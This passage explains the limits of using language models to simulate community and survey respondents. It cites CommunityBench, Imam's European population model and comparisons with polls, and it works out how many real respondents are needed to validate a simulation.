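A developer without interviews could describe a community using what its members write. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested this on 6,919 Reddit communities. They gave 17 language models a profile of a community, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the community preferred, as measured by its votes. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four replies.

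It was harder to predict how opinion was divided. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the replies was at most 0.17. Accuracy was also lower in smaller communities, which a pool is most likely to lack.

By contrast, GPT-4o correctly identified the community behind a set of replies and votes 84% of the time. It did nearly as well without the votes, so it was mostly recognising the topic or style, which is apparently much easier than working out what a group likes.

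Votes are a rough measure of preference, and Lin and Wei had to infer the vote counts from net scores. A reply's votes may also depend on when it appeared, so even a longstanding member might not score very highly on this test. Longer extracts from the community's conversations did improve the predictions, which is consistent with the interview results.

### Training and checking without real answers

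Developers want simulated respondents where real answers are scarce, but training and checking a simulation both require real answers. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, for example, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published results, each giving one group's answers to one question. The model starts from a reference, usually the national result, and predicts how the group's answers differ from it.

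On 278 new questions, almost all from survey series the model had trained on, an average of 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.6% when using the national figure. On a transport operator's survey of a different kind, an earlier version's adjustments increased the error from 5.1% to 6.2%. Imam has a safeguard that drops the adjustments and uses the reference in such cases, but setting it required real answers to half of the survey's questions. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the model or its training data, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

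Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a similar pattern for the polling firm Verasight, which has the opposite commercial interest. One simulation came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Simulations can also be wrong on heavily polled questions. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), simulated approval of Trump stayed at 46% while the real figure fell from 37% to 34%.

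Testing the method on well-recorded groups and trusting it for the others would avoid this circularity only if the errors were about the same size for both. The results for infrequent internet users and small Reddit communities suggest that errors are larger for groups with less data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends checking models against human responses for every new application, partly because the models' answers can differ from people's when a small change in wording greatly alters a question's meaning.

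How many people would such a check need? For a question with two answers, the number of real group members required for a margin of error $m$ is

$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the share choosing one of the answers and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The number is largest when the group is evenly split, so a developer who doesn't know the split should use $p = 0.5$. The last column assumes that one person in a thousand belongs to the group.

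| Margin of error | Real members needed | People to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 97,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 385,000 |
| 3 percentage points | 1,068 | 1,068,000 |

At the rates assumed for finding 20 people without a sense of smell, screening for 385 would cost about £58,000. The formula also assumes a random sample of the group, which a patients' association would not provide. A smaller sample could be enough to estimate the average error over many questions, but it would not reliably show which answers were wrong.

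A developer who had recruited 385 real members could train directly on their judgements. If each member compared 50 pairs of recipes, the developer would have 19,250 real choices. Simulation could then extend those choices to recipes that nobody had time to judge, and the 385 people could check a sample of the results.
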